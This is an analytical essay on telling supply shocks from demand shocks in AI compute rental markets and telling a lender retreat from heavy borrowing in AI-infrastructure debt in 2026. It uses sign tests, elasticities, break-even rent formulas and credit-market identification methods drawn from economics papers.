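The sign test changes its answer when expected capacity growth passes 30%, the actual rate. The supply shift becomes larger than the demand shift only when expected growth passes about 40%. Between 30% and 40%, the sign test correctly indicates a supply problem, although demand did more to raise rents. A forecaster could easily be ten points off on capacity growth, so a verdict that depends on this range deserves little confidence.

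The baseline can also be biased. If it comes from companies' own targets for new data centres, and those targets tend to be optimistic, the method will show a supply shortfall every year. A better baseline starts from the share of promised capacity that companies delivered in the past.

The date of the baseline also matters. Suppose lenders pull back in October, and capacity planned for the following summer never gets built. The missing capacity shows up as a negative supply shift against a September baseline, but not against one from the following January, which already allows for the cancelled projects. A forecaster using the January baseline hasn't made a mistake, but will miss the financing squeeze. To catch it, a forecaster should keep old baselines and compare each outcome with what people expected one and two years earlier, as well as last quarter.

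With the 49% baseline, the supply shift is negative for any η of zero or more, but the demand shift is positive only if ε is above 0.28. If users barely respond to rents, they rented fewer GPU-hours than expected because they wanted fewer. If ε is above 0.77, demand moved further than supply, because users who cut back sharply when rents rise must have wanted far more in the first place to have rented as much as they did.

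### Narrowing the elasticities

Oil economists have had a similar argument for years. Kilian and Murphy (2012), in *Why Agnostic Sign Restrictions Are Not Enough*, studied monthly data from 1973 to 2008 and tried 1.5 million ways of splitting the prediction errors into supply and demand shocks. Sign restrictions left 30,860 models, with no basis for choosing between those in which supply disruptions had a large effect on the oil price and those in which the effect was modest and demand mattered more.

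Kilian and Murphy then looked at what the models implied about oil producers. One model with large supply effects implied a supply elasticity of 1.89, meaning that producers would raise output by almost 2% within a month of a 1% price rise, which few oil economists would believe. Kilian and Murphy capped the elasticity at 0.0258, based on past episodes. Only 80 models met this limit, and none of them gave supply disruptions a large effect. Even with a cap three times as high, the largest effect of a supply disruption on the price was well under half of what it had been without a cap.

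This result is impressive, but it depends heavily on one assumption. Baumeister and Hamilton (2017) proposed a less restrictive approach that includes uncertainty about the model in the uncertainty of the answer. They have since questioned the validity of this whole family of oil models, and Kilian has replied.

A forecaster can apply a rough version of the second approach to compute in ten minutes with a spreadsheet. Suppose they think ε lies between 0.3 and 1.0 and η between 0 and 0.3, with all values equally likely. With the 49% baseline, supply moved further than demand in about 60% of the combinations. This conclusion is much weaker than the one from the single calculation, and it is probably closer to what the data can support. Uncertainty about the baseline would weaken it further.

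An **instrument** is an event that shifts one curve but not the other, which makes it possible to measure an elasticity instead of guessing it. In an appendix to a 1928 book on tariffs, Philip Wright described these as events that "affect demand conditions without affecting cost conditions", or the reverse. He used them to estimate the elasticities of supply and demand for butter and flaxseed. Stock and Trebbi infer that his instruments were the price of a substitute, which shifts demand, and the yield per acre, which shifts supply.

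Suppose a fault in the electricity grid takes some data centres offline for a month, so that GPU-hours in use fall by 0.05 in logs and rents rise by 0.10. The fault did not change what users want, so the market must have moved along the demand curve, and the demand elasticity ε is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5. If a popular programming agent then comes out, and rents rise by 0.10 while GPU-hours in use rise by 0.02, the supply elasticity η is 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2, provided owners' costs and plans have not changed. Estimates from a single event are unreliable because other things will have happened in the same month. Wright's method uses many events and compares how strongly price and quantity each move with the instrument.

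Good instruments are hard to find in this market. A delay at a chip factory is a fairly clean instrument for supply, provided that renters don't respond to the news by signing contracts early. A product launch works for demand over a few weeks, but over a year it may also lead investors to fund more data centres, which increases supply. Export rules are poor instruments because they can remove buyers in one country and increase the supply of chips in another.

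Credit conditions are also a poor instrument because they affect both supply and demand. When lenders become more cautious, neoclouds add fewer chips, but startups also have less money to rent them. Shapiro's longer paper found a similar effect on both sides of the wider economy. A surprise tightening of monetary policy reduced demand-driven inflation by about 1.5 percentage points over two years and seemed to raise supply-driven inflation by about half a point, perhaps because companies passed on higher borrowing costs. The second estimate is too noisy to distinguish from zero.

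### When every chip has a renter

The sign test depends on demand being able to change the quantity, which it can't do quickly in a sold-out market. Kilian and Murphy cite the common view that the short-run supply elasticity of oil is very low when producers have no spare capacity, and the same should hold for data centres. The supply curve is almost vertical, η is close to zero, and a jump in demand raises rents but adds almost no GPU-hours.

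If demand is 0.20 higher than expected, with ε = 0.5 and η = 0, and capacity arrives on schedule, rents rise by 0.40 and the quantity surprise is zero, so the sign test is inconclusive. If just 2% of the capacity is late instead, quantity is 0.02 below the baseline and rents are 0.44 above it. The test now points to a fall in supply, although demand caused about nine-tenths of the rise in rents. Converting megawatts into chips involves errors much larger than 2%, so in a full market the sign of the quantity surprise may be little better than a coin toss.

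The formulas are more reliable than the signs. If η is near zero, the supply shift is almost equal to the quantity surprise, regardless of how rent changes. In this example, the forecaster would correctly find a supply shift of −0.02 and a demand shift of +0.20, as long as the estimate of ε is right. An error of a few points in capacity would change both numbers slightly but not the conclusion.

When providers keep their listed prices unchanged and turn customers away, the rent stays below the level where supply meets demand, so the demand formula gives too small a shift. Full capacity can also hide a fall in demand. If some customers in the queue give up, the chips remain in use and only the rent falls. Quantity drops below the baseline later, once the queue is gone.

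Longer periods help somewhat. Over a year or two, owners can order chips and lease data halls, so η is higher and strong demand should visibly raise the quantity. But a two-year baseline for AI compute is much less reliable than a six-month one.

### Different causes with the same signs

Even a perfect estimate of the supply shift would not show whether money or chips were missing, because a shortage of either keeps the same GPU-hours off the market. Beckers objected more generally that "supply" and "demand" are loose categories that combine very different forces. The demand shift is ambiguous too, since it can reflect investors' money as well as paying customers.

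A shortage of one product can also raise demand for its substitutes. Shapiro found that when oil supply fell, the price of fuel oil rose and its quantity fell, as expected, while the price and quantity of propane, kerosene and firewood both rose. The firewood figures alone showed a rise in demand, but the cause was a lack of oil. Similarly, renters who can't get a B200 may take H100s instead, raising both the rent and the use of H100s above what was expected. So the H100's rent is a good guide to demand for H100s, but some of that demand may result from a shortage of newer chips. The remedy is to run the test on several chips and on the total, measured in H100 equivalents.

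A forecaster can learn more by applying the sign test one step up the supply chain, to the server market. If chips or memory are short, the supply of servers falls, so prices rise above expectations and shipments fall below them. If neoclouds can't borrow, demand for servers falls, so prices and shipments should both fall below expectations. Server makers' price increases in January 2026 fit the first pattern better.

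This second test can fail in two ways. Hyperscalers with plenty of cash may buy the servers that neoclouds can no longer afford, which changes who owns the chips but hardly affects total shipments or prices. A shortage of power or data halls also looks the same as a shortage of credit, because companies don't order servers they have nowhere to run.

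## How a withdrawal of capital changes rents and capacity

When investors and lenders become less willing to fund AI compute, rents can rise or fall, depending on whether owners or renters run short of money. These effects arrive at different times, so a single credit squeeze can lower rents this quarter and raise them next year.

### Four ways a lack of money reaches the rental market

| Who runs short of money | What they do | Effect on rents | Delay |
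|---|---|---|---|
| Builders of new capacity | Cancel or postpone projects | Up | About a year, longer if they also need power |
| Companies that planned to buy chips | Rent instead | Up | Weeks to months |
| Users that spend more than they earn | Cut their usage | Down | Days for on-demand rentals, up to years under contract |
| Owners who cannot service their debts | Sell chips or rent them out cheaply | Down | Until they miss a payment or fail to refinance |

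Lenders who withdraw now mainly affect capacity a year or more ahead, because most of the chips a cancelled project would have added were not due for many months. In June 2026 the chief executive of Baseten, which runs AI models for other businesses, said that a buyer of 1,000 GPUs had to wait 12 to 15 months (Wallstreetcn, *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double*, 2026). Power takes longer, and Feeley cites a Berkeley Lab figure of 61 months from grid request to operation for the median American power project completed in 2025. Rents can move earlier, though, if renters see the gap coming and sign contracts in advance.

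When lenders cut back, companies may rent chips they would otherwise have bought. Suppose a company with $10 million wants to own 1,000 chips that cost $50,000 each. If lenders advance 80% of the cost, it needs $10,000 of its own money per chip and can afford all 1,000. If they advance only 50%, it needs $25,000 per chip and can afford 400. If it still needs the computing power, it will try to rent the other 600, so rents rise at once while chip orders fall. The effect fades if someone else buys those 600 chips and rents them out. With a waiting list of more than a year, a hyperscaler probably would buy them.

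When their investors' money runs out, on-demand customers can stop renting that day, but customers with take-or-pay contracts must keep paying, so they are more likely to sublet first. But subletting does not prove that money is short. One startup that was reselling compute in December 2026 earned tens of millions of dollars a month, according to Faisal, and developers were trying to cover the cost of servers that sat idle between training runs.

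An owner who cannot meet its debt payments will accept almost any rent that covers the cost of keeping the chips running. Its lenders may also take over. McNulty (2026) reports in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* that, under a $5 billion loan xAI signed in June 2025, lenders can seize Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, and rent it out until the loan is repaid. She doubts this would go smoothly, because about 9% of data-centre GPUs fail each year, or roughly 50 a day in a cluster of that size, and the engineers who know its quirks may leave. A default could therefore reduce the supply of chips for a while before flooding the market with cheap ones.

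With the illustrative elasticities from the previous section (0.5 for demand and 0.2 for supply), rents first fall and then rise. In the first few months of a squeeze, startups cut demand by 0.05 in logs and distressed owners add 0.03 to supply, so rents fall by 0.08 / 0.7 = 0.11, or about 11%. A year later the distressed sales are over and cancelled projects have left supply 0.15 below the baseline, while demand is still 0.05 below it. Rents are now 0.10 / 0.7 = 0.14 above the baseline, or about 15%. A forecaster who looked only at the first few months would conclude that there was too much compute.

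Chip orders are less ambiguous than rents, since they should fall in all four cases.

### The break-even rent

The cost of capital also affects rents directly. The break-even rent is the rent at which an owner just recovers the price of a chip plus the return that its lenders and shareholders require. If L is the advance rate, i the interest rate on the debt and e the return shareholders want, then

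- **average cost of capital:** r = L × i + (1 − L) × e
- **break-even rent** = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ (8,760 × u)

where K is the cost of the chip, n its working life in years, and u the share of the year's 8,760 hours for which it earns rent. The part before the division sign turns the purchase price into equal yearly payments.

Suppose a chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network, and runs for four years at 80% use. Debt costs 9% and equity 25%. If lenders advance 80% of the cost, the average cost of capital is 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 25% = 12.2%. The owner then needs $16,531 a year over 7,008 paid hours, a break-even rent of $2.36 an hour. If lenders advance only 50%, the cost of capital rises to 17%, the owner needs $18,227 a year, and the break-even rent is $2.60, about 10% higher.

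| Change from the first case | Average cost of capital | Break-even rent | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% advance rate, debt at 9% | 12.2% | $2.36 | |
| Debt at 12.5% | 15.0% | $2.50 | 6% |
| Chip costs 10% more | 12.2% | $2.59 | 10% |
| 50% advance rate | 17.0% | $2.60 | 10% |
| Chip lasts three years | 12.2% | $2.98 | 26% |
| No loan at all | 25.0% | $3.02 | 28% |
| Chip in use 60% of the time | 12.2% | $3.15 | 33% |

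The 12.5% interest rate is the highest xAI paid on its 2025 loan, according to McNulty. Even that rate affects the break-even rent less than how long the chip lasts or what share of the time it is rented. Changes in central bank rates matter even less. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* described new scrutiny of chip loans after the Federal Reserve raised rates, but a quarter-point rise adds only about a cent to the break-even rent.

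Running costs further reduce the percentage effect of credit terms on the break-even rent. Golden, in *How to Invest in GPUs*, advises owners to pay less than $200 per kilowatt a month for data-centre space and to aim for less than 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. An eight-GPU B200 server draws 12 to 14 kilowatts. At Golden's upper limits, space and electricity cost about 76 cents per rented hour for each chip, before staff and other costs. With these costs included, the break-even rent rises 8%, from $3.12 to $3.36, when lenders cut the advance rate.

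The 25% return on equity is the weakest assumption here. Shareholders bear less risk when a company has less debt, so they might settle for 20%, and the lower advance rate would then raise the break-even rent by only 5% before running costs. If the fears that drove lenders away also led shareholders to ask for 30%, the rise would be 16%. Higher funding costs could raise rents by a similar amount. In a model by Nishball and colleagues, a neocloud's pre-tax profit margin drops from 14.8% to 5.4% when its funding cost goes from 5.62% to 10%. Rents would have to rise by about 11% to restore that margin, assuming other costs stay the same.

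If owners could get no loans at all and passed on the whole cost, rents before running costs would rise by 28%. Actual increases in 2026 were larger. One-year H100 rents rose 38% in five months, and Ornn's B200 index rose 48% in three. Baseten's cloud providers told it that its B200 rent would rise 94%, from $2.63 to $5.10, when its contract came up for renewal in October. Capital costs alone would explain a 94% increase only if investors required a return of about 52% a year on every dollar invested. Owners also bought most H100s long before 2026, and worse terms on new loans don't change what those chips cost them. More expensive capital can therefore explain at most a small part of the rise in rents.

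Lenders could still have a large effect by refusing to lend, because the resulting shortage of new chips drives up rents on existing ones. With the elasticities above, a 38% rise in rents would require a supply shortfall of about 20%. That shortfall is more than the industry would have added in the five months if it had expected to grow by 49% a year. But if users hardly respond to rents (a demand elasticity of 0.3) and owners don't respond at all, a 9% shortfall is enough. The size of the rise therefore rules out expensive credit as the main cause, but not a refusal to lend.

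### Buying versus renting

A company can use the same arithmetic to decide when to buy its chips. Baseten's old rent of $2.63 an hour comes to $3.29 per useful hour if the company pays around the clock and uses the chips 80% of the time. Owning costs $3.12 per useful hour with an 80% loan, including running costs and assuming that a B200 also costs $50,000 all-in. At the old rent, owning was therefore only about 5% cheaper than renting.

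At a rental price of $5.10, the renter pays $6.38 per useful hour. An owner with a 50% loan pays $3.36, and one with no loan pays $3.78. Poor credit terms barely affect the comparison, so a company that keeps renting at that price must have another reason. It may lack the cash for the down payment, or it may need the chips sooner than a supplier can deliver them. The calculation also assumes that the company will still want the chips in four years, which it may doubt.

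All three reasons existed in 2026. Nishball and colleagues describe startups with plenty of cash that wanted large clusters on short contracts to reach their next funding round quickly. Baseten reported a wait of 12 to 15 months, which is a physical reason to rent. So a surge in renting is weak evidence that buyers have lost their loans.

By November, though, some startups that had always rented were struggling to find enough capacity and had begun to buy chips, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. This is roughly what we would expect when rents are far above the cost of owning. It fits poorly with the idea that companies rent because nobody will lend them the money to buy, although these may be the startups that still had access to money.

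### Are soaring rents a credit crunch in disguise?

The financial blog ZeroHedge has attributed soaring rents to a credit crunch, which would make them a sign of weakness in the AI boom. For this to be right, lenders must have started lending less against chips and would-be buyers must have started renting instead, both before rents rose.

There is little published evidence on advance rates. CoreWeave's first chip-backed loan, in 2023, advanced about 70% of the cost, according to Data Gravity, and Nishball and colleagues still described 70–80% as typical in July 2026. These figures show no sign of a general cut in advance rates during the spring, when rents were rising fastest.

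*Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (Reuters, 1 October 2026) is the best reporting on a later change. It found that banks and investors value the chips lower than Nvidia does. Lower valuations can reduce loans even if the advance rate stays the same. If a bank values a $50,000 chip at $40,000 and advances 75% of that, the owner gets $30,000, or 60% of the chip's cost. By the formula above, this raises the break-even rent by about 5%.

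The clearest documented cut is in bank lending to private credit funds, not in lending against GPUs. These funds lend to neoclouds, among many others, and borrow from banks against the loans they have made. The law firm Troutman (2026) reports that banks typically advanced 60–70% of the value of those loans, and that since the second half of 2025 they have charged more and reduced advance rates for some sectors. This could leave the funds with less to lend to neoclouds.

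Timing is a bigger problem for the argument. H100 rents had already soared in the winter before AI debt issuance fell. Worldwide issuance was still $113 billion in June 2026 and dropped to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026). By mid-October, Hoffman (2026) saw lenders growing more fearful in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*. The autumn rise in B200 rents fits the timing better, but only companies that switched from buying to renting could have affected it so quickly, because capacity cancelled in September would mostly have arrived in 2027.

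Nvidia's 110% growth in data-centre revenue also doesn't rule out a collapse in purchases, because revenue lags orders. With a waiting list of a year or more, Nvidia can keep filling old orders for several quarters after new ones stop. Lead times would shorten before revenue fell.

Rents for different contract lengths offer another check. In July, Nishball and colleagues put a one-year rental of a GB300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, at $6.75 an hour and a six-year rental at about $4.00. A general rise in the cost of capital would lift both rents. The $2.75 gap suggests that renters were paying for immediate access to chips they expected to become cheaper. Some of the gap comes from finance, because a neocloud offering short rentals has to borrow without a long contract behind it, at roughly four percentage points more. By the formula above, that adds only about 16 cents an hour for a $50,000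 chip.

The argument is stronger when limited to borrowers without a hyperscaler's backing. In mid-2026, Nishball and colleagues described financing as one of the most significant obstacles to making compute "broadly available to everyone". They report that lenders have almost no appetite for anything but five-year deals backed by a hyperscaler, and that hyperscalers cannot guarantee trillions of dollars of such deals. Large laboratories could still get capacity built, while everyone else competed for what was left. This credit shortage in one part of the market can raise short-term rents even while total capacity is growing fast.

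Lenders in this part of the market refuse loans more often than they charge high interest rates, partly because of regulation. Feeley points out that life insurers, the main lenders in private data-centre debt, must hold roughly nine times as much capital against a bond rated B as against one rated A−. A borrower that slips below investment grade therefore loses many of its potential lenders. Gasteiz Research's *Financing Small AI Data Centers* describes one way to fill this gap for small operators. A trading firm guarantees the cluster's income up to an agreed level in return for part of the profit when rents are high, and the guarantee shrinks as the operator repays its loan.

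### Prepayment as a source of finance

Customers can replace lost lending by paying in advance. If lenders cut the share of a $50,000 chip's price that they will finance from 80% to 50%, the owner is $15,000 short. A four-year contract at $3.25 an hour is worth about $114,000, so a 13% prepayment covers the shortfall. Rents need not change, so someone who watches only rents would miss the drop in lending.

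Full prepayment can remove the need for lenders. One year's rent at $6.75 an hour comes to about $59,000, more than the chip costs in this example. Nishball and colleagues note that some neoclouds could fund an entire cluster this way, without using any of their own cash.

Large prepayments can mean that sellers have strong bargaining power or that they cannot borrow. The first explanation fitted spring 2026 well, when SemiAnalysis found customers accepting previously unusual prepayments above 20% on contracts of four years or more, while neoclouds obtained higher rents and chose the start and end dates. By July both explanations applied. The neoclouds that asked for full payment up front were offering one-year rentals, which lenders did not want to finance, but they could get those terms only because demand was strong. A prepayment can also simply protect the seller in case a customer goes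 bankrupt.

The discount for paying early can help separate these cases. A neocloud that would otherwise have to raise equity at 25% should be willing to take up to 11% off a one-year rental if the customer pays upfront instead of monthly. A customer whose capital costs 12% gains from any discount above 6%. A neocloud that needs the cash would therefore normally offer a discount between the two. If it asks for full payment upfront and gives no discount, it probably has more customers than it can serve. Few outsiders see individual contracts, but a startup shopping for compute could ask several providers for their monthly and upfront prices.

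### The collateral loop

Falling rents can also cause a shortage of capital. Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and John Moore described the general mechanism in *Credit Cycles* (1997), using the example of land, which farmers need for production and also pledge as security for their loans. When land prices fall, farmers can borrow less, so they buy less land, and its price falls further. This can turn a small shock into a large one, and expecting lower prices later is enough to reduce lending now.

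For compute, the loop starts when rents fall. Lower rents make chips worth less, so lenders lend less against them. Neoclouds that relied on new loans to repay old ones then have to sell or rent out their chips cheaply, which lowers rents again. But lending increases the supply of chips, unlike that of land. When lenders withdraw, fewer new chips arrive, which pushes rents back up after a year or so. The loop can therefore do the most damage in the first year, or if users lose their funding at the same time.

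Feeley gives an example with assumed figures, in which a $1 billion cluster is financed with a $700 million loan. If the cluster's resale value follows the 57% drop in H100 spot rents between late 2023 and October 2025, it is worth $430 million after two years. Feeley notes that the example ignores repayments. If the neocloud repaid the loan in five equal yearly instalments at 9% interest, it would owe $456 million after two years, slightly more than the cluster is worth. With four instalments it would owe $380 million, which the cluster's value would fully cover.

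Feeley's figure stops in October 2025, just before one-year H100 rents began to rise sharply, and it comes from SemiAnalysis's composite index, which did not show the shortage. He wrote that a lasting recovery in H100 rents would change his view but that he saw none. The contract market, however, had been recovering for much of the year.

CoreWeave's newest credit agreement has no appraisal clauses, which suggests that a lower chip price would not by itself force the company to repay early. Pressure is more likely to come when customers' contracts end. CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan of August 2026 runs for about five years, but the contracts behind it last about three on average, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). If CoreWeave repaid such a loan in equal yearly payments at 9% interest, it would still owe about 45%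 after three years and would have to pay that from whatever rents the chips earned then.

The loop may work faster among private credit funds. Troutman explains that a fund whose borrowing exceeds the limit set by the value of its loans has to close the gap quickly or default. A fund with $1 billion of loans can borrow $650 million at a 65% advance rate. If the bank cuts the rate to 55%, the fund may have to find $100 million, and the easiest way is to stop making new loans. It could then refuse to lend to a neocloud whose customers and chips are as good as before. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, has also warned that banks' funding lines to the vehicles behind AI data centres could spread shocks through refinancing pressure.

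High rents make chips more valuable as collateral, so lenders should be more willing to lend during a shortage. If lenders become cautious while rents are still high, they are probably worried about what chips will earn once the current contracts end, or whether customers can keep paying. Whether such worries are justified for CoreWeave's August loan should become clear from about 2029.

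## Telling a retreat by lenders from heavy borrowing

By the autumn of 2026 AI companies were paying more to borrow. Lenders may have become less willing to lend, or companies may have asked for so much money that lenders wanted a higher return. The difference matters for capacity forecasts because heavy borrowing pays for new data centres, while a retreat by lenders leaves some planned ones unbuilt.

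The sign test also works for credit, where the price is the spread and the quantity is the amount of new debt companies raise.

| Spread against baseline | New debt against baseline | What must have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wider | More | Companies wanted to borrow more |
| Wider | Less | Lenders pulled back |
| Narrower | More | Lenders became keener |
| Narrower | Less | Companies wanted to borrow less |

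Suppose forecasters expected hyperscalers to borrow $200 billion in a year at a spread of 1.0 percentage points. If hyperscalers borrow $300 billion at 1.3 points, they must have wanted more credit than forecast. If they borrow $150 billion at 1.3 points, lenders must have pulled back. As with rents, a large rise in demand for credit can hide a smaller retreat by lenders.

The yield, a lender's whole return, is a poor substitute for the spread because it also rises when the central bank raises rates, as the Federal Reserve did in 2026. Demand for credit also differs from demand for compute, since a company may borrow more either because its customers want more GPU-hours or because its own cash no longer covers its building plans.

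Companies that expect credit to become scarce may borrow early, which makes a coming retreat by lenders look like heavy borrowing. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) quotes a filing in which a committee of Meta's board thought it prudent to raise money "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". Meta was planning to raise $95 billion by selling shares, but the same reasoning applies to debt.

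### The mix of bank loans and other debt

Economists faced this problem long before AI, when they tried to explain why bank lending tends to fall after a central bank tightens policy. Banks could be holding back, or companies could want fewer loans. *Monetary Policy and Credit Conditions* (Kashyap, Stein and Wilcox, 1993) looked at commercial paper, a form of short-term debt that large American companies can sell directly to investors instead of borrowing from a bank. If companies want less credit, they should use less of both, but if banks are holding back, companies should turn to commercial paper.

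Suppose companies have $80 billion of bank loans and $20 billion of commercial paper, so banks supply 80% of the total. If companies need 10% less credit, loans fall to $72 billion and paper to $18 billion, and the banks' share is still 80%. If banks instead withdraw $10 billion and companies replace $8 billion of it with paper, loans fall to $70 billion, paper rises to $28 billion, and the banks' share drops to 71%.

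Kashyap and colleagues found that after the central bank tightened monetary policy, companies issued more commercial paper while bank loans fell. These shifts seemed to affect investment, even after allowing for interest rates and output, so commercial paper probably did not fully replace the loans.

Oliner and Rudebusch (1996), in a comment on *Monetary Policy and Credit Conditions*, objected that the totals combine very different companies. In their data, credit of all kinds moved from small companies to large ones after a monetary tightening. Large companies rely less on banks, so the banks' share of the total fell even though it hardly changed within either group.

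The objection is serious for AI debt, because hyperscalers sell a lot of bonds and neoclouds depend mostly on loans. If lenders stopped lending to every neocloud while hyperscalers borrowed more, the overall mix would move towards bonds even if no company switched from loans to bonds. A proper test would need monthly totals of new loans and new bonds for each group. It should count loans on the date banks agree to them, because borrowers often draw chip loans in stages and balances can keep rising for months after banks stop making new commitments.

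Published debt totals rarely separate bonds from loans. *香港数据中心贷款出售案 凸显银行融资上限* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, puts debt for AI infrastructure at $334.5 billion by late July, almost twice the figure for all of 2025, but combines the two.

Individual deals give rough evidence of whether lenders are retreating. In August a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley planned to move $15 billion of debt for a Texas data centre from their own books to the bond market, according to Wallstreetcn's account of Financial Times reporting. This suggests that the banks had little room for more loans. But the article also describes bonds as cheaper and faster than bank loans, which would attract borrowers even if banks were willing to lend.

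Nebius, a neocloud, moved in the opposite direction. It explored selling high-yield bonds in September, dropped the idea in October and took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup instead, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). The reluctant lenders here were probably bond investors. Counting only the shelved bond would wrongly suggest that Nebius had lost access to credit.

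### One borrower, several lenders

Khwaja and Mian (2008), in *Tracing the Impact of Bank Liquidity Shocks*, compared loans to the same company from different banks. After Pakistan's unexpected nuclear tests in 1998, the government restricted withdrawals from dollar accounts, and banks that relied on those accounts lost more of their deposits than other banks did. A company that borrowed from two banks had the same need for credit at both. If its loan from the harder-hit bank shrank more, the cause was probably that bank's loss of deposits.

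In simplified form, they estimated

- **change in loan** = company effect + β × change in the bank's liquidity

The company effect takes the same value for all of a company's loans, so it absorbs the company's demand for credit. The estimate of β was 0.6, so if one bank's liquidity fell by 5% and another's by 15%, the company's loan from the second bank shrank by about 6 percentage points more.

Large companies, especially those with strong business or political ties, replaced all the lost credit by borrowing elsewhere. Small companies could not, and their total borrowing fell sharply. An earlier version of the paper, *Tracing the Impact of Bank Liquidity Shocks* (Mian and Khwaja, 2006), also found that hard-hit banks were less likely to keep lending to old clients or to take on new ones.

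To run this test on AI debt, a researcher would need to know how much each lender advanced to each borrower. Bank supervisors may have this data, but outsiders mostly don't. The researcher would also need something that restricted some lenders for reasons unrelated to the borrower. Banks' internal limits on lending to one industry come close. By July 2026, the French bank Crédit Agricole had reached its limit for data centres and was trying to sell about $19 million of a 2023 loan to a Hong Kong project, according to 中财网. The sum is small, but the limit presumably applied to new borrowers too. An outsider could check whether banks that have reached such limits drop out when a company such as CoreWeave raises its next loan, and whether other lenders lend more.

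This method can miss the most dangerous kind of retreat, in which every lender loses confidence at once. All of a company's loans then shrink together, and the company effect absorbs the whole decline. The comparison would show no difference between banks, which could be misread as evidence that lenders had not pulled back.

### The excess bond premium

Simon Gilchrist and Egon Zakrajšek (2012), in *Credit Spreads and Business Cycle Fluctuations*, used bond prices instead of loan amounts. They calculated the spread between the yield on individual American corporate bonds from 1973 to 2010 and the yield on hypothetical government bonds with the same payments. They then predicted each spread from the bond's features and the company's distance to default, which measures how far the value of its assets exceeds its debts, relative to how much that value fluctuates. The average gap between actual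 and predicted spreads is the excess bond premium, the part of the spread that default risk does not explain.

This premium accounted for most of spreads' ability to predict the economy. Unexpected increases in the premium preceded falls in consumption, investment, output and share prices. Gilchrist and Zakrajšek interpreted a rise as a sign that the financial sector had become less able to bear risk and was therefore supplying less credit.

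A crude version already exists for AI. Yuri Seliger, a credit analyst at Bank of America, told Reuters that spreads on ten-year hyperscaler bonds had widened by about 50 basis points (half a percentage point) between January and early November 2026. Spreads for high-quality industrial companies without ties to AI had widened by about 20 basis points, so about 30 basis points of the widening were specific to hyperscalers.

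Some of those 30 points reflect higher risk. In late October the rating agency S&P cut its outlook for Meta from stable to negative, citing negative cash flow and uncertain spending plans. As an illustration, if investors now think hyperscalers are 0.1 percentage points more likely to default each year, and expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, the extra risk accounts for 6 basis points, which would leave a premium of 24.

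A proper estimate would need many traded bonds and a long history. Hyperscalers had little debt until recently, neoclouds have few bonds, and most chip loans rarely trade. Distance to default also depends on share prices, which fall when investors become pessimistic about AI, so a loss of confidence may appear in the model as higher default risk.

Even a perfect estimate of the premium could not show on its own that lenders are retreating. Investors who already hold a lot of Meta's debt may want a higher return before buying more, even if their view of Meta hasn't changed. So the premium has to be read together with the amount of debt issued.

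### The trap in CoreWeave's loans

Someone who plotted CoreWeave's 2026 loans by date, at 2.25, 4.5 and 5.5 points, would conclude that lenders had more than doubled their price within a few months.

But the later loans relied on weaker customers or shorter contracts. The 2.25-point loan was rated A3, well within investment grade, while the 4.5-point loan was rated Ba2, five steps lower. Data Gravity explains that the 5.5-point loan also left lenders with the risk that CoreWeave would have to find new customers. The gap is therefore very weak evidence about whether lenders charged more in August than in March.

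Average spreads have the same problem. Suppose lenders charge a spread of 2.25 points on loans backed by a hyperscaler's contract and 5.5 points on the rest, and never change their terms. If 80% of lending is backed by such contracts, the average spread is 2.9 points. If that share drops to 40%, the average rises to 4.2 points. If lenders refuse the riskier loans altogether, the average falls to 2.25 points, even though credit has become much harder to get.

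Comparing loans to different companies doesn't help show whether lenders are retreating. CoreWeave borrowed at 2.25 points in March, Nebius at 2.5 in July and Lambda, another neocloud, at 3.0 in August. Zankore, a new AI company in Indonesia, agreed to pay 3.3 points on a loan that banks announced in September, according to 中财网's *英伟达31亿AI芯片贷款销售遇阻 背书仍未敲定* (2026). The steady rise could reflect riskier borrowers rather than tighter lending, since Lambda's loan was rated two steps below CoreWeave's and Zankore had existed for only about a month.

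The best remedy is to follow a single bond or loan after its issue, since its terms stay the same. Reuters reported that CoreWeave's bonds had dropped sharply in price by early November. The drop is better evidence of a change over time than the three loans, though part of it may reflect bad news about CoreWeave itself. When it isn't possible to follow a single bond or loan, a forecaster should compare only loans with the same rating, contract length and type of customer.

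### Hyperscalers borrowed more and paid more

The evidence for the strongest borrowers points to heavy borrowing, because their spreads widened while they issued far more debt. Investment Executive's *The AI buildout has entered its debt era* (2026) puts their corporate bond issuance at $121 billion in 2025, more than four times the average of the previous four years, and at about $170 billion by the middle of 2026. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers' AI-related bonds to exceed $305 billion for all of 2026, more than double the year before, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

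The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* had already predicted that companies would raise about half of the money for AI infrastructure externally, mostly as debt, so heavy borrowing was less of a surprise. It also described credit spreads as narrow by historical standards, so some widening may have been a return to normal.

Goldman Sachs expects hyperscaler debt issuance to grow from $250 billion in its 2026 estimate to $420 billion in 2027, according to Reuters. This forecast doesn't show that lenders will supply the money, though people have cited it as a sign that credit is still flowing. Companies that plan to spend more than they earn will need to borrow whether or not lenders agree. Goldman's 2026 figure is also $55 billion below the Bank of England's, so a forecaster who takes the baseline from one count and the outcome from the other could mistake a difference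 in definitions for an unexpected change in borrowing.

Estimates of AI's share of the bond market are even less consistent. IEEE ComSoc's *AI Debt Wave Implications* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal figure that 49% of new investment-grade bonds in 2026 had some link to AI. The Bank of England's figure for hyperscalers was about 8%. The Bank's figure implies a total of about $3.8 trillion, so it presumably covers the whole world, while the Journal's probably covers only the United States. The Journal's figure also seems to include chipmakers, data-centre developers and utilities.

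Monthly totals can also mislead because a few huge deals dominate this market, so quarterly totals are safer. Parekh counted a steep drop in AI debt issuance between June and September, which, together with wider spreads, would suggest a sharp retreat. But by early November SpaceX had closed its $40 billion borrowing and Microsoft had raised another $25 billion.

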